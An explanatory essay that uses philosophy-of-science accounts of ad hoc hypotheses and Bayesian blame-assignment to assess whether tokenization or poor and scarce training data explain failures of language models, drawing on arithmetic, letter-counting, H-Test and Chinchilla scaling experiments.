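Schindler instead calls a rescue ad hoc when neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave such a reason for Neptune, because it implies that a planet deviating from its predicted orbit is being pulled by something else. By contrast, Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy had no good reason for its account of why Mercury and Venus never appear more than about 28° and 47° from the Sun. His followers decreed that the centres of the small circles on which these planets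 moved must stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, the limits follow from the layout, since both planets have orbits inside the Earth's.

Copernicus also needed ad hoc assumptions. If the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody could see a shift. He answered that the stars were much further away than people thought, though nothing in the astronomy of his time supported this. He was right, but telescopes could not detect the shift until the nineteenth century. Max Planck likewise introduced the quantum of energy to fit measurements of radiation from hot bodies. He had no theoretical reason for it, and physicists took decades to find one. So an ad hoc rescue can be true, and Schindler allows scientists to use one when they have nothing better.

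Vulcan followed from Newton's theory just as well as Neptune did, but it did not exist. Schindler's test therefore helps decide whether a rescue deserves investigation, but the investigation is still needed to find out whether the rescue is true.

When applied to scaling, the test separates excuses that sound alike. A language model learns from the tokens it receives, so there is good general reason to expect a format that obscures digits to hurt its arithmetic. Adding parameters without adding data brings diminishing returns, so there is also reason to suspect a shortage of text. The claim that a model was too small has weaker support, because the loss curve does not link a missing ability to any particular model size.

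Some writers doubt that there is an objective fact about whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. The historian Gerald Holton noticed that scientists' complaints about ad hoc hypotheses are full of aesthetic words such as "artificial" and "contrived", and that opinions vary between scientists and over time. J. C. Hunt concluded in 2012 that the matter is "largely in the eye of the beholder". Schindler replies that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, nobody could object to patching a theory at will. He also points out that scientists may disagree only because some of them are mistaken.

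### When has a theory earned a defence?

In 1990 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that protecting a theory's core by adjusting the assumptions around it is rational only if the theory "already has money in the bank, an impressive track record". *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary that shares its title with Meehl's paper, quotes the passage. A theory builds this track record by predicting things that would be very strange coincidences if it were false.

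Meehl's illustration was a weather forecast. Predicting that it will rain at some point next April earns almost nothing. Naming the five days on which it will rain earns more, and giving the number of millimetres on each day earns a great deal. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out the formula that Meehl proposed for scoring this:

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{\text{error}}{\text{range}}\right)\times\left(1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{range}}\right)$$

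"Range" is the span of values that were plausible before the test, "tolerance" is the width of the interval the theory predicted, and "error" is how far outside that interval the result fell. Suppose a correlation could be anything from −1 to 1, and is found to be 0.4. A theory that predicted only a positive correlation was correct, and scores $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A theory that predicted a value between 0.1 and 0.3 was wrong, and scores $0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 0.86$. Meehl offered the index as rough and tentative, but this ordering is sensible, because a near miss by a precise theory can be more impressive than a correct prediction by a vague one.

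Meehl distrusted predictions that give only a direction because, in large samples, almost everything in psychology correlates with almost everything else. When he and his colleague David Lykken tested every pair of variables in one large data set, 92% of the pairs showed a statistically significant relationship, including one between boys' choice of shop class and which Lutheran synod they belonged to. A prediction that two things will be related is therefore likely to succeed even if the theory behind it is bad. "A larger model will score higher on this test" has a similar weakness, because scores on many tests rise together as models grow, and many rival theories would predict the same.

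Scaling has some record of successful predictions, but most of it supports the weak version. GPT-3's loss came out very close to a trend fitted to much smaller models, which would be quite a coincidence without some real regularity. So if a new model's loss came out slightly too high, its developers would be right to look for a bug before giving up the power law. The strong version has made far fewer predictions that precise, so a defender who cites the loss curve to excuse a missing ability is using evidence for the weak version to defend the strong one.

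Meehl's principle is about whether a theory is worth defending. If it is, its defenders must still decide which assumption to blame. Meehl gave no rules for that decision, and doubted that anyone had any.

### Dividing the blame by probability

When a prediction fails, probability theory can be used to divide the blame among the assumptions behind it. Dorling (1979) and Strevens (2001) developed the best-known versions of this approach. Both start from how confident someone is in each assumption before the test and use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident they should be afterwards.

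Let $H$ be a scaling claim, for instance that models of a stated recipe and size will pass a certain arithmetic test. Let $A$ be the assumption that the tokenizer does not hinder the model's arithmetic. Suppose someone gives $H$ a probability of 0.6 and $A$ a probability of 0.5, and regards the two as independent. The model's chance of failing is 0.1 if both are true, 0.9 if exactly one is true, and 0.95 if neither is true. The model then takes the test and fails.

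| Scaling claim | Tokenizer | Probability before | Chance of failure | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Not in the way | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| True | In the way | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| False | Not in the way | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| False | In the way | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.284 |

The products add up to 0.67, the overall chance of failure. Dividing each product by 0.67 gives the last column. The two rows in which the claim is true now add up to about 0.45, so confidence in scaling has fallen from 0.6. Confidence that the tokenizer is not in the way has fallen further, from 0.5 to 0.31.

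Now change only the starting confidence in the tokenizer:

| Confidence beforehand that the tokenizer is not in the way | Scaling claim after the failure (0.60 before) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 |

The same failure barely lowers the claim's probability if researchers already strongly suspected the tokenizer, but cuts it by more than half if they had good evidence that the tokenizer was fine. The size of the drop therefore depends on independent evidence about the auxiliary assumption. Under Bayes' rule, it doesn't matter whether researchers get that evidence before or after the failure. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tokenizer is fine, sees the model fail, and then gets evidence from a separate experiment that would have raised the 0.5 to 0.9 before the failure should also end up with a probability of 0.23 for the main claim.

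Blaming a real fault does little to protect the scaling claim if that fault was unlikely to cause the failure. The 0.9 in the second row of the first table assumes that a bad tokenizer would very probably cause this particular failure. That is plausible if the model failed at long sums, but much less so if it lost track of who was speaking in a story. Suppose a bad tokenizer would raise the chance of failure only to 0.3 when the scaling claim is true. With $A$ back at 0.5, the probability of the claim then falls to 0.24.

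Strevens's version is simpler. He assumes that the failure affects $H$ only by ruling out the combination of $H$ and $A$, which gives

$$P(H \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1 - P(A \mid H)}{1 - P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}\;P(H)$$

where $P(A \mid H)$ is the probability of $A$ if $H$ is true. With the same starting values, the claim falls to 0.43 when $A$ is at 0.5 and to 0.13 when $A$ is at 0.9. The second figure is well below 0.23, mainly because the formula leaves no room for a model to fail by bad luck when both assumptions are true. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two approaches, prefers Dorling's.

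The calculation also explains Meehl's principle. A theory with a strong record is protected by its high starting probability. If $H$ starts at 0.9 and $A$ at 0.5, the failure lowers the probability of $H$ only to 0.83. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 should end at 0.12, so two people can watch the same model fail and still disagree widely without either reasoning badly. One of Gershman's central points about human beliefs in general is that resistance to bad news need not come from wishful thinking. On his account, "ad hoc" is only a label for an auxiliary hypothesis that fits the bad result well but was improbable to begin with.

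The weakness of the Bayesian reconstruction is that it depends on prior probabilities, so a defender who wants to protect the claim can simply assign a low prior to the tokenizer being adequate. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the reconstruction does not solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists often do solve it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a Popperian position with a similar practical implication, since auxiliary assumptions can themselves pass or fail tests. The schools disagree about what probability means in science, but on any of these views the defender should test the tokenizer.

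### Five questions for a rescue

These accounts suggest five questions to ask when someone excuses a model's failure:

1. Can anyone test the excuse apart from the failure? Telescopes could look for both Neptune and Vulcan. If the only sign that a model's training data were poor is that the model failed, the excuse adds nothing to the failure.
2. Did the defender state it beforehand? A model has many parts, and after a failure it is always possible to pick one that seems suspicious. Listing the doubtful assumptions before the test prevents this. Neptune would not pass, since Le Verrier and Adams proposed it to explain irregularities that astronomers already knew about, but a late excuse can make up for it by passing a separate test.
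3. Does it specify which failures will vanish and which will stay? A tokenizer that obscures digits should harm long sums more than questions about a story. If the model does equally badly at both, the tokenizer is at most part of the explanation.
4. Has fixing the blamed part, with size held constant, removed the failure? This is the most direct evidence available, and AI researchers can often get it, whereas Le Verrier could not remove a planet to see what happened. If the repaired model is also larger, nobody can tell which change helped.
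5. Does it follow from the theory's own reasons? An excuse that the theory or background knowledge would have led people to expect deserves a higher probability before anyone tests it.

A clear yes to the fourth question can outweigh a no to the second, so the answers can't simply be counted. A yes to the fifth is only a reason to investigate, as Vulcan shows. In the Bayesian calculation, the first, fourth and fifth questions help estimate how likely it is that the blamed part was at fault, and the third helps estimate whether that fault would have caused this failure.

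The defence "it was too small" needs a different version of the fourth question, because the defender is blaming size. The experiment should keep the recipe the same and increase the size by an amount the defender named in advance.

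## Does tokenization explain the failures blamed on it?

Defenders of scaling blame various parts of a language model for its failures. The tokenizer is among the easiest of these to test, because researchers can change how it splits text without making the model larger.

### How byte-pair encoding works

Most large language models use some variant of byte-pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts* as a way of compressing text. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the two neighbouring items that occur together most often, joins them into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

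Suppose the whole text consists of "the" five times, "hen" three times and "then" twice.

| Step | Most common pair | Times it occurs | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | t·h·e, h·e·n, t·h·e·n |
| 1 | h + e | 10 | t·he, he·n, t·he·n |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | the, he·n, the·n |
| 3 | he + n | 3 | the, hen, the·n |

The tokenizer cuts new text by applying the same joins in the same order, so "when" becomes "w" and "hen", while "then" becomes "the" and "n". "Hen" and "then" rhyme and share three letters, but they have no token in common. The model receives only an identification number for each token, and those numbers don't show that the two words are spelled or pronounced alike. It can still learn that they rhyme, for example from poems that pair them, but it has to learn this separately for a great many pairs of words.

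GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and its tokenizer can split words in strange places. In *bpe blues*, nostalgebraist showed that GPT-2's tokenizer turns "farther" into a single token in the middle of a sentence, but into "F", "art" and "her" at the beginning of one. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

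Tokenization causes more trouble with numbers. A second post by nostalgebraist, *bpe blues +*, lists how the GPT-2 tokenizer splits four-digit numbers, and GPT-3 kept that style of tokenizer. The GPT-2 tokenizer leaves 2500 whole, but splits 3500 into 35 and 00, 4500 into 4 and 500, and 4761 into 4, 76 and 1. To add such numbers in columns, a model must first have learned which digits each token contains and which column each digit belongs in.

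GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a tidier system, which cuts every long number into groups of three digits starting from the left. People put commas in starting from the right, and the difference matters for addition:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Sum | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

In the right-hand column, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it (080 + 456 = 536, and so on). In the left-hand column, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its group boundaries are one place out of line with theirs. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, but the first token of the answer holds only the first three digits. The fourth goes at the start of the next token, after a carry changes it from 2 to 3.

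### The excuse in 2020

Gwern tested GPT-3 in June 2020 and found it much better than GPT-2 at most kinds of writing. It had improved far less at rhymes, puns, anagrams and arithmetic. He blamed byte-pair encoding, because these tasks all depend on letters, sounds or digits that the tokens hide.

Besides the effect of commas on GPT-3's addition, he had some evidence from anagrams. GPT-3 solved them better when he put spaces between the letters, which gave each letter its own token. He also concluded, unusually for a believer in scaling, that if the tokenizer was at fault, no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and greater size would bring only minor improvements.

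The evidence that tokenization explains the failures was weaker for rhyme than for anagrams. Gwern tried several ways of spelling out the sounds, including the International Phonetic Alphabet, but none helped as much as his changes had with anagrams. GPT-3 was probably trained on little phonetic text, so this result isn't decisive. Rhyming may also fail because a model that writes one token at a time cannot revise a line, and so may reach the end of it with no suitable rhyme available. A model that worked in letters would have the same difficulty.

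In *bpe blues +*, nostalgebraist was less certain. He thought he would struggle with such a number system himself, but he had expected the same problem to be "horribly limiting" for words, yet GPT-3 wrote very well. He concluded that it might not matter, though he couldn't see why not. He still would have improved the tokenizer before changing anything else in the model.

### Regrouping the digits

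Singh and Strouse ran the cleanest test of whether tokenization explains arithmetic errors. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ninety random additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, preceded by eight solved examples. Each model did the same sums twice, once with plain digits, which the tokenizer grouped from the left, and once with commas, which made the tokenizer group the digits from the right.

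| Model (March 2023 version) | Plain digits | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

For GPT-3.5, this is the difference between 68 correct sums and 88, with the same model and the same arithmetic.

Singh and Strouse tested two other possible reasons why commas helped. One was that the models' training text contained more sums with commas, but GPT-3.5 did about equally well when they replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. The other was that a longer input gives the model more computation to work with. They tried lengthening the plain version with extra spaces, and also putting separators in the wrong places by counting from the left. Neither raised the score to the level reached with correctly placed commas.

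The errors also matched the explanation closely. In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 with plain digits did well when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added. When the answer had an extra digit, it got only 8.25% right. Apart from a few malformed answers, its wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and the fourth digit is the first one after the token boundary. More carries make a sum harder for people, but they made no clear difference to GPT-3.5.

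GPT-3.5 could still identify the digits, however. When the solved examples showed it how to rewrite each problem with commas before adding, it did nearly as well as when Singh and Strouse supplied the commas. The version with commas still consists of tokens, so the experiment shows that a particular way of grouping digits does harm, not that tokens in general do.

### Removing the tokenizer

A more drastic remedy is to train models on bytes, the units in which computers store text (one for each ordinary English letter). The obstacle is the extra computation. Tokens in Meta's Llama 3 average 4.4 bytes, so a model of the same design that processed each byte separately would need more than four times as many steps for the same text.

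*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed to process bytes by grouping them into patches of varying length. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch begins wherever the uncertainty is high. Once a familiar name has started, the rest is easy to predict and fits in one long patch. A large network does most of the computation on whole patches, while two small networks convert bytes into patches and back again. Unlike tokens, patches leave the individual bytes available to the model.

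"Byte Latent Transformer: Patches Scale Better Than Tokens" compares byte-level models with Llama 3 models trained using the same amount of compute. The byte-level models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to 4 trillion bytes of text. They handled noisy input better and scored higher on tests of spelling and phonology, as we would expect if tokenization caused failures on such tasks. On ordinary tests they roughly matched Llama 3, and some versions needed up to 50% less compute to run but scored slightly lower.

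The rough tie also suggests that tokens don't cause most of what language models get wrong. If they did, removing them should have produced a large improvement everywhere for the same compute. Pagnoni and colleagues report some qualitative gains in reasoning, but the main benefits were in efficiency and in handling letters. Their comparison isolates the effect of tokenization less well than the one with commas, because they changed the architecture along with the input. Work on the approach continues, for instance in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026).

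### Counting letters

The best-known failure blamed on tokenization is miscounting the letters in "strawberry". One explanation, raised in the discussion of *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, is that the model receives the word as one opaque token. A participant proposed giving models a tool that splits the word into letters they can count.

Larger collections of such problems give this explanation only partial support. *CharBench* (2025) tested open and proprietary models, whose average accuracy was as low as 43.6% and 32.3% on some tasks. Models were worse at locating a letter in a word when the letter was inside a longer token, as one would expect if tokens conceal positions. But when models counted how many times a letter occurs, their accuracy was only weakly related to how the tokenizer had split the word, and more strongly related to the word's length and the correct count.

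*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models counted letters better in words with fewer tokens. This looks like stronger evidence against the tokenization excuse, because if tokens conceal letters, single-token words should be the hardest and splitting them up should help. Part of the reason may be that words with few tokens tend to be short and common, so the result doesn't show that splitting a given word would do harm. Models also had more trouble counting vowels than consonants, although tokens conceal both equally well.

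Some researchers still regard tokenization as the root of the problem. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduces ten practical tasks that depend on single characters and require little reasoning, including reading maps and tables made of text. It tests nine advanced models and reports that they still struggle with basic operations on characters. Because the tasks require little reasoning, weak reasoning is a less likely cause of the poor scores, but only changing the tokenizer could show that it is responsible.

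### A dispute over ten simple tasks

Bruce Lee and JaeHyuk Lim released *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* in February 2024, originally under the title "Tasks That Language Models Don't Learn". They compare a language model to Mary, a scientist in a philosophical thought experiment who knows every fact about colour but has never seen any. They argue that a model trained only on text similarly lacks access to how language looks and sounds, and that more text will not make up for this.

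Their test, H-Test, has ten tasks. In each one, the model gets up to 50 examples labelled A or B and must label new ones, without being told the rule. Guessing gives 50%. Tokens would conceal the answer in some tasks much more than in others:

| Rule for group A | Example of A | Example of B | Do tokens conceal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the same backwards | wow | Debby | Yes |
| One word has a stray capital | owl calculates in The hall adventurously | iguana reads with interest expertly | Partly, since "The" and "the" are unrelated tokens |
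| Ends with punctuation | Island in the morning Elevator! | Ice cream! in the forest Teacher | Hardly, since punctuation marks usually have their own tokens |
| Repeats a word | Book wall fast fast jumps. | intently drives meals Car. | No, since the same token normally occurs twice |

Four students who looked at the examples each worked out all ten rules. Most of the models scored close to 50%, whether they received four examples or fifty. Asking them to reason step by step generally lowered their scores, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task made no significant difference. Lee and Lim said it would count against their claim if a stronger text-only model did better than a weaker one from the same family. They did not find this in their tests, where the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 44.8% and the 13-billion version scored 49.2%.

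Gwern replied online that these tests were about characters, and that all the models involved used tokenizers that discard characters. Nobody had tried changing the tokenizer. He pointed to Google's T5, which spells badly, and to ByT5, a version that works on bytes and spells far better even though it was also trained only on text. He also argued that size could solve the problem without a new tokenizer. Google's PaLM models, which shared the same tokenizer and data, had gone from spelling as few as 32% of words correctly at 8 billion parameters to 89% at 540 billion. Models can learn to spell this way because web text includes typing errors, alphabetical lists and words spelled out with hyphens. Gwern added that the skill was fragile and failed on invented words.

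One of the two researchers answered that tokenization couldn't explain failures at repeated words or final punctuation. GPT-4 had made one of its biggest jumps on repeated words, from 50.5% to 98%. Gwern said he did not need to explain these tasks. He thought that tokenization probably affected punctuation, and that small artificial tests like the repeated-word one often give noisy results, with scores that stay flat and then jump at some model size.

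So Lee and Lim predicted that text-only models would stay near chance however large they became. Gwern predicted that models working in characters would do much better, and that larger models would eventually improve even with tokens. The later results were awkward for both sides:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text-only model (Llama 2, 13 to 70 billion parameters) | 49.2% | 44.8% |
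| Images added to a text model (Yi 34B to LLaVA 34B) | 30.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | about 62% | 76.2% |

Because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also accept images, Lee and Lim place them outside their original claim. But adding images to Yi only brought it up to about chance, so images alone don't account for the jump, and Lee and Lim say they cannot explain it. They also withdrew the early GPT-4 scores, which were above 80% and included the 98% for repeated words, after failing to reproduce them a few weeks later.

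GPT-4o still used tokens but reached human level on palindromes, which depend on letters as directly as anything in the test. The tokenizer had therefore not made information about letters inaccessible. The result fits Gwern's claim that later models would improve, but size was only one of many differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The result fits less well with his 2020 expectation that scaling would bring only minor improvements in rhyming as long as the tokens remained. The PaLM figures were already hard to reconcile with that expectation, at least for spelling.

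Gwern's two arguments are also hard to falsify together, because a larger model's failure can be blamed on the tokenizer and its success credited to scale. Giving H-Test to a byte-level model and a token-based model trained with the same compute would have been informative, but neither side ran that experiment.

### Failures that the tokenizer cannot explain

Language models also fail at tasks where letters and digits play no part. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues report that models have trouble counting words and reversing lists, and they attribute such limitations to the models' training to predict text. Tokenization could arguably make counting words harder, because some words take several tokens, but reversing a list only requires copying the items in a different order. Tokenization is also a poor explanation for GPT-3's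 difficulty in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Tokenization could be blamed even for the failures of a model that works in single characters. Gwern has described how GPT-3 made a spelling error about which African countries begin with K. Somebody quoted it online, and search engines then repeated it as an answer. A later character-level model could learn this mistake from web pages. That may well happen, but a defender who can blame another model's tokenizer can use this excuse for any failure of this kind. The claim would need separate support, such as finding the error in the training text.

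### How the excuse does on the five questions

The answers are different for each kind of failure:

| Question | Long sums | Letters in words | Rhymes in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it separately? | Yes, by regrouping the digits | Yes, by separating the letters or training on bytes | Yes, by training on characters or sounds |
| Did anyone state it beforehand? | Yes, four years before the test by Singh and Strouse | Yes, for recent models | Partly, since *bpe blues* had criticized GPT-2's tokenizer but did not mention rhyme |
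| Does it specify which failures will vanish? | Yes, down to the fourth digit | For positions, but not for counts | Only roughly |
| Did fixing it remove the failure at the same size? | Almost entirely | It reduced the failure | No, though the only fixes tried were changes to the prompt |
| Does it follow from how the models work? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but so does the inability to revise a line |

Tokenization is a legitimate excuse for failures on long sums, and a critic who cited GPT-3.5's errors on plain digits as evidence that it couldn't add would have been wrong. It is also a real handicap in tasks involving letters, but it explains only part of those failures, and models can partly overcome it. It was a reasonable guess about GPT-3's trouble with rhymes, though the decisive test was missing. It is an ad hoc explanation for failures with repeated words and reversed lists.

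Even the best of these results only removes an objection to the view that larger models gain new abilities. Adding commas to the numbers fixed the sums without changing the model's size, so the fix is not evidence for that view.

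## Does scarce or poor data explain the failures?

Blaming the training data can mean that a model had too little text for its size, that the text was full of errors and junk, or that it was clean and plentiful but lacked the examples a task required. Defenders of scaling often don't distinguish between these complaints, though each needs a different experiment. All of these experiments require training another model, so they cost more than a test that only adds commas to numbers.

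### Too little text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, as a compute budget $C$ grows, the best number of parameters $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of training tokens $D$ only as $C^{0.27}$. By this estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed a similar pattern. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, about as many as the much smaller GPT-3.

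Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that such models had far too little text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible error, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for limited parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. The published constants were somewhat off because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's figures and obtained $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

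Since compute is about $6ND$, more parameters on a fixed budget mean less text. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more text. The best $N$ therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With the corrected constants, that exponent is 0.51, so parameters and text should grow about equally.

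For Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained one at the top of that range, called Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. In this table, the penalties and losses come from putting each model's size and data into the corrected formula, and the test scores are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues measured:

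| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited parameters (nats) | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text (nats) | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss (nats) | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| WinoGrande | 70.1% | 74.9% |

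Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little training text. According to the formula, even an infinite number of parameters would have lowered its loss only to 1.95, slightly better than that of Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size. Anyone who blamed Gopher's mistakes on too few parameters was therefore recommending an expensive change that would have done almost nothing to fix them.

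The comparison is not perfectly clean, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of data, and had only two runs of this size. Still, "it had too little text" was a good excuse, because it specified how much text would be enough and could be refuted by a test that held compute constant. It does badly on only one of the five questions for a rescue, the one about which failures will vanish. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including one on mathematical induction. The differences may be noise, but no one could have used the formula to predict which tasks would improve. The comparison is strong evidence for the weak version but only indirect evidence for the strong one.

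### Why the earlier advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by not adapting the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The schedule controls the size of the parameter adjustments at each stage of training. Two papers tested this suspicion in 2024, and both found that the schedule explains little.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, began with a set-up close to the original one and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs on two sets of web text. The figures are the exponent with which the best model size grows as compute grows:

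| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Dropping the decay, but tuning the optimizer for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting figures are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' direct fit gave 0.88, which they then adjusted to allow for batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments.)

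During warm-up, the opening phase of training, the adjustments start small and gradually grow. Kaplan and colleagues made this phase equally long for every model, so for small models it could last longer than the best training run. Small models therefore used more text than they should have just to finish the warm-up, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as those in the 2020 study, and counted parameters the same way, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Porian and colleagues also find that the counting mattered,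 but add the warm-up and the tuning as causes. On either account, choices that hardly affect large models distorted the results from small ones, and developers extrapolated those results to models a hundred times bigger.

The correction has held up. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the Chinchilla data and again got an exponent of about 0.50, though with a margin of error more than forty times wider than Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. When a model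 like that fails, the failure can't be blamed on too little text for its size.

### Poor text

To test whether text quality is at fault, researchers need to change the text and keep the model's size the same. Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of web data selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the HumanEval programming problems. A version with 350 million parameters built the same way solved 45%, so nearly quadrupling the size added less than six percentage points.

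The follow-up, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters with different data:

| Training data | HumanEval | GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text only | 17.2% | under 3% |
| Textbook-like data, no web text | 34.1% | 40.2% |
| Both | 41.4% | 44.6% |

These are large differences for models of the same size, but they don't isolate the effect of data quality. A textbook has fewer errors than an average web page, but it also has many more worked exercises, so the models may have gained from seeing the right kind of example. Some exercises may have resembled the test questions. The two higher GSM8K scores also came from having the model write a short program to get each answer. And GPT-3.5 is a much larger model, so the small ones benefited indirectly from its scale.

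Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran a better-controlled version of the experiment. They fixed the architecture and training procedure at each of several model sizes and varied only the dataset. Every dataset in the main competition comes from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, so the datasets differ in how that pool was filtered. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the details of the filter moved the MMLU score from 35% to 44%. A longer training run on the best dataset produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64%. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%.

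Poor training text does cause failures, and the harm can be large. If a model was trained on badly filtered data, a critic could easily be wrong to treat its low score as evidence of what models of that size can't do. But this doesn't show that poor text caused any particular failure.

### When "good data" means data that worked

Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for choosing training text in these experiments. The best filter they tried was a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words, and they judged it the best because models trained on its selections scored highest. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but it causes a problem when used to define good data. If good data are whatever data make a model succeed, then the claim that "a large enough model with good data will pass this test" cannot be false, because any failure would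 show that the data weren't good.

Measuring data quality before the run in question avoids this problem. Li and colleagues' results offer one way to do this, because the rankings of datasets carried over between model sizes. Across ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores of models with 7 billion. For models with 2.8 billion, the correlation was 0.98. A defender can therefore rank datasets using small models and announce the winner before training the large one. If the large model then fails on the winning dataset, "you should have used one of the others" is a weak reply. The defender can still say that nobody has found good enough data yet, since a ranking only identifies the best of the datasets people have tried.

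Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, go further and define quality without reference to any model's score. In the simplest version, quality $Q$ is the share of tokens that are not corrupted, so a dataset with 10% corrupted tokens has a $Q$ of 0.9. They add it to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$, estimated from experiments, measures how much corruption matters. The paper motivates the formula with simpler problems in which the effect of noise is known. When a model learns to sort items into two classes and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong at random, $D$ examples are only about as useful as $D(1-2\eta)^2$ clean ones. With 10% of the labels wrong, a million examples are about as useful as 640,000 clean ones. The experiments used translation and text-prediction models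 trained on datasets of three sizes, with noise added at seven levels. The paper reports that the formula also predicted losses that were not used to fit it.

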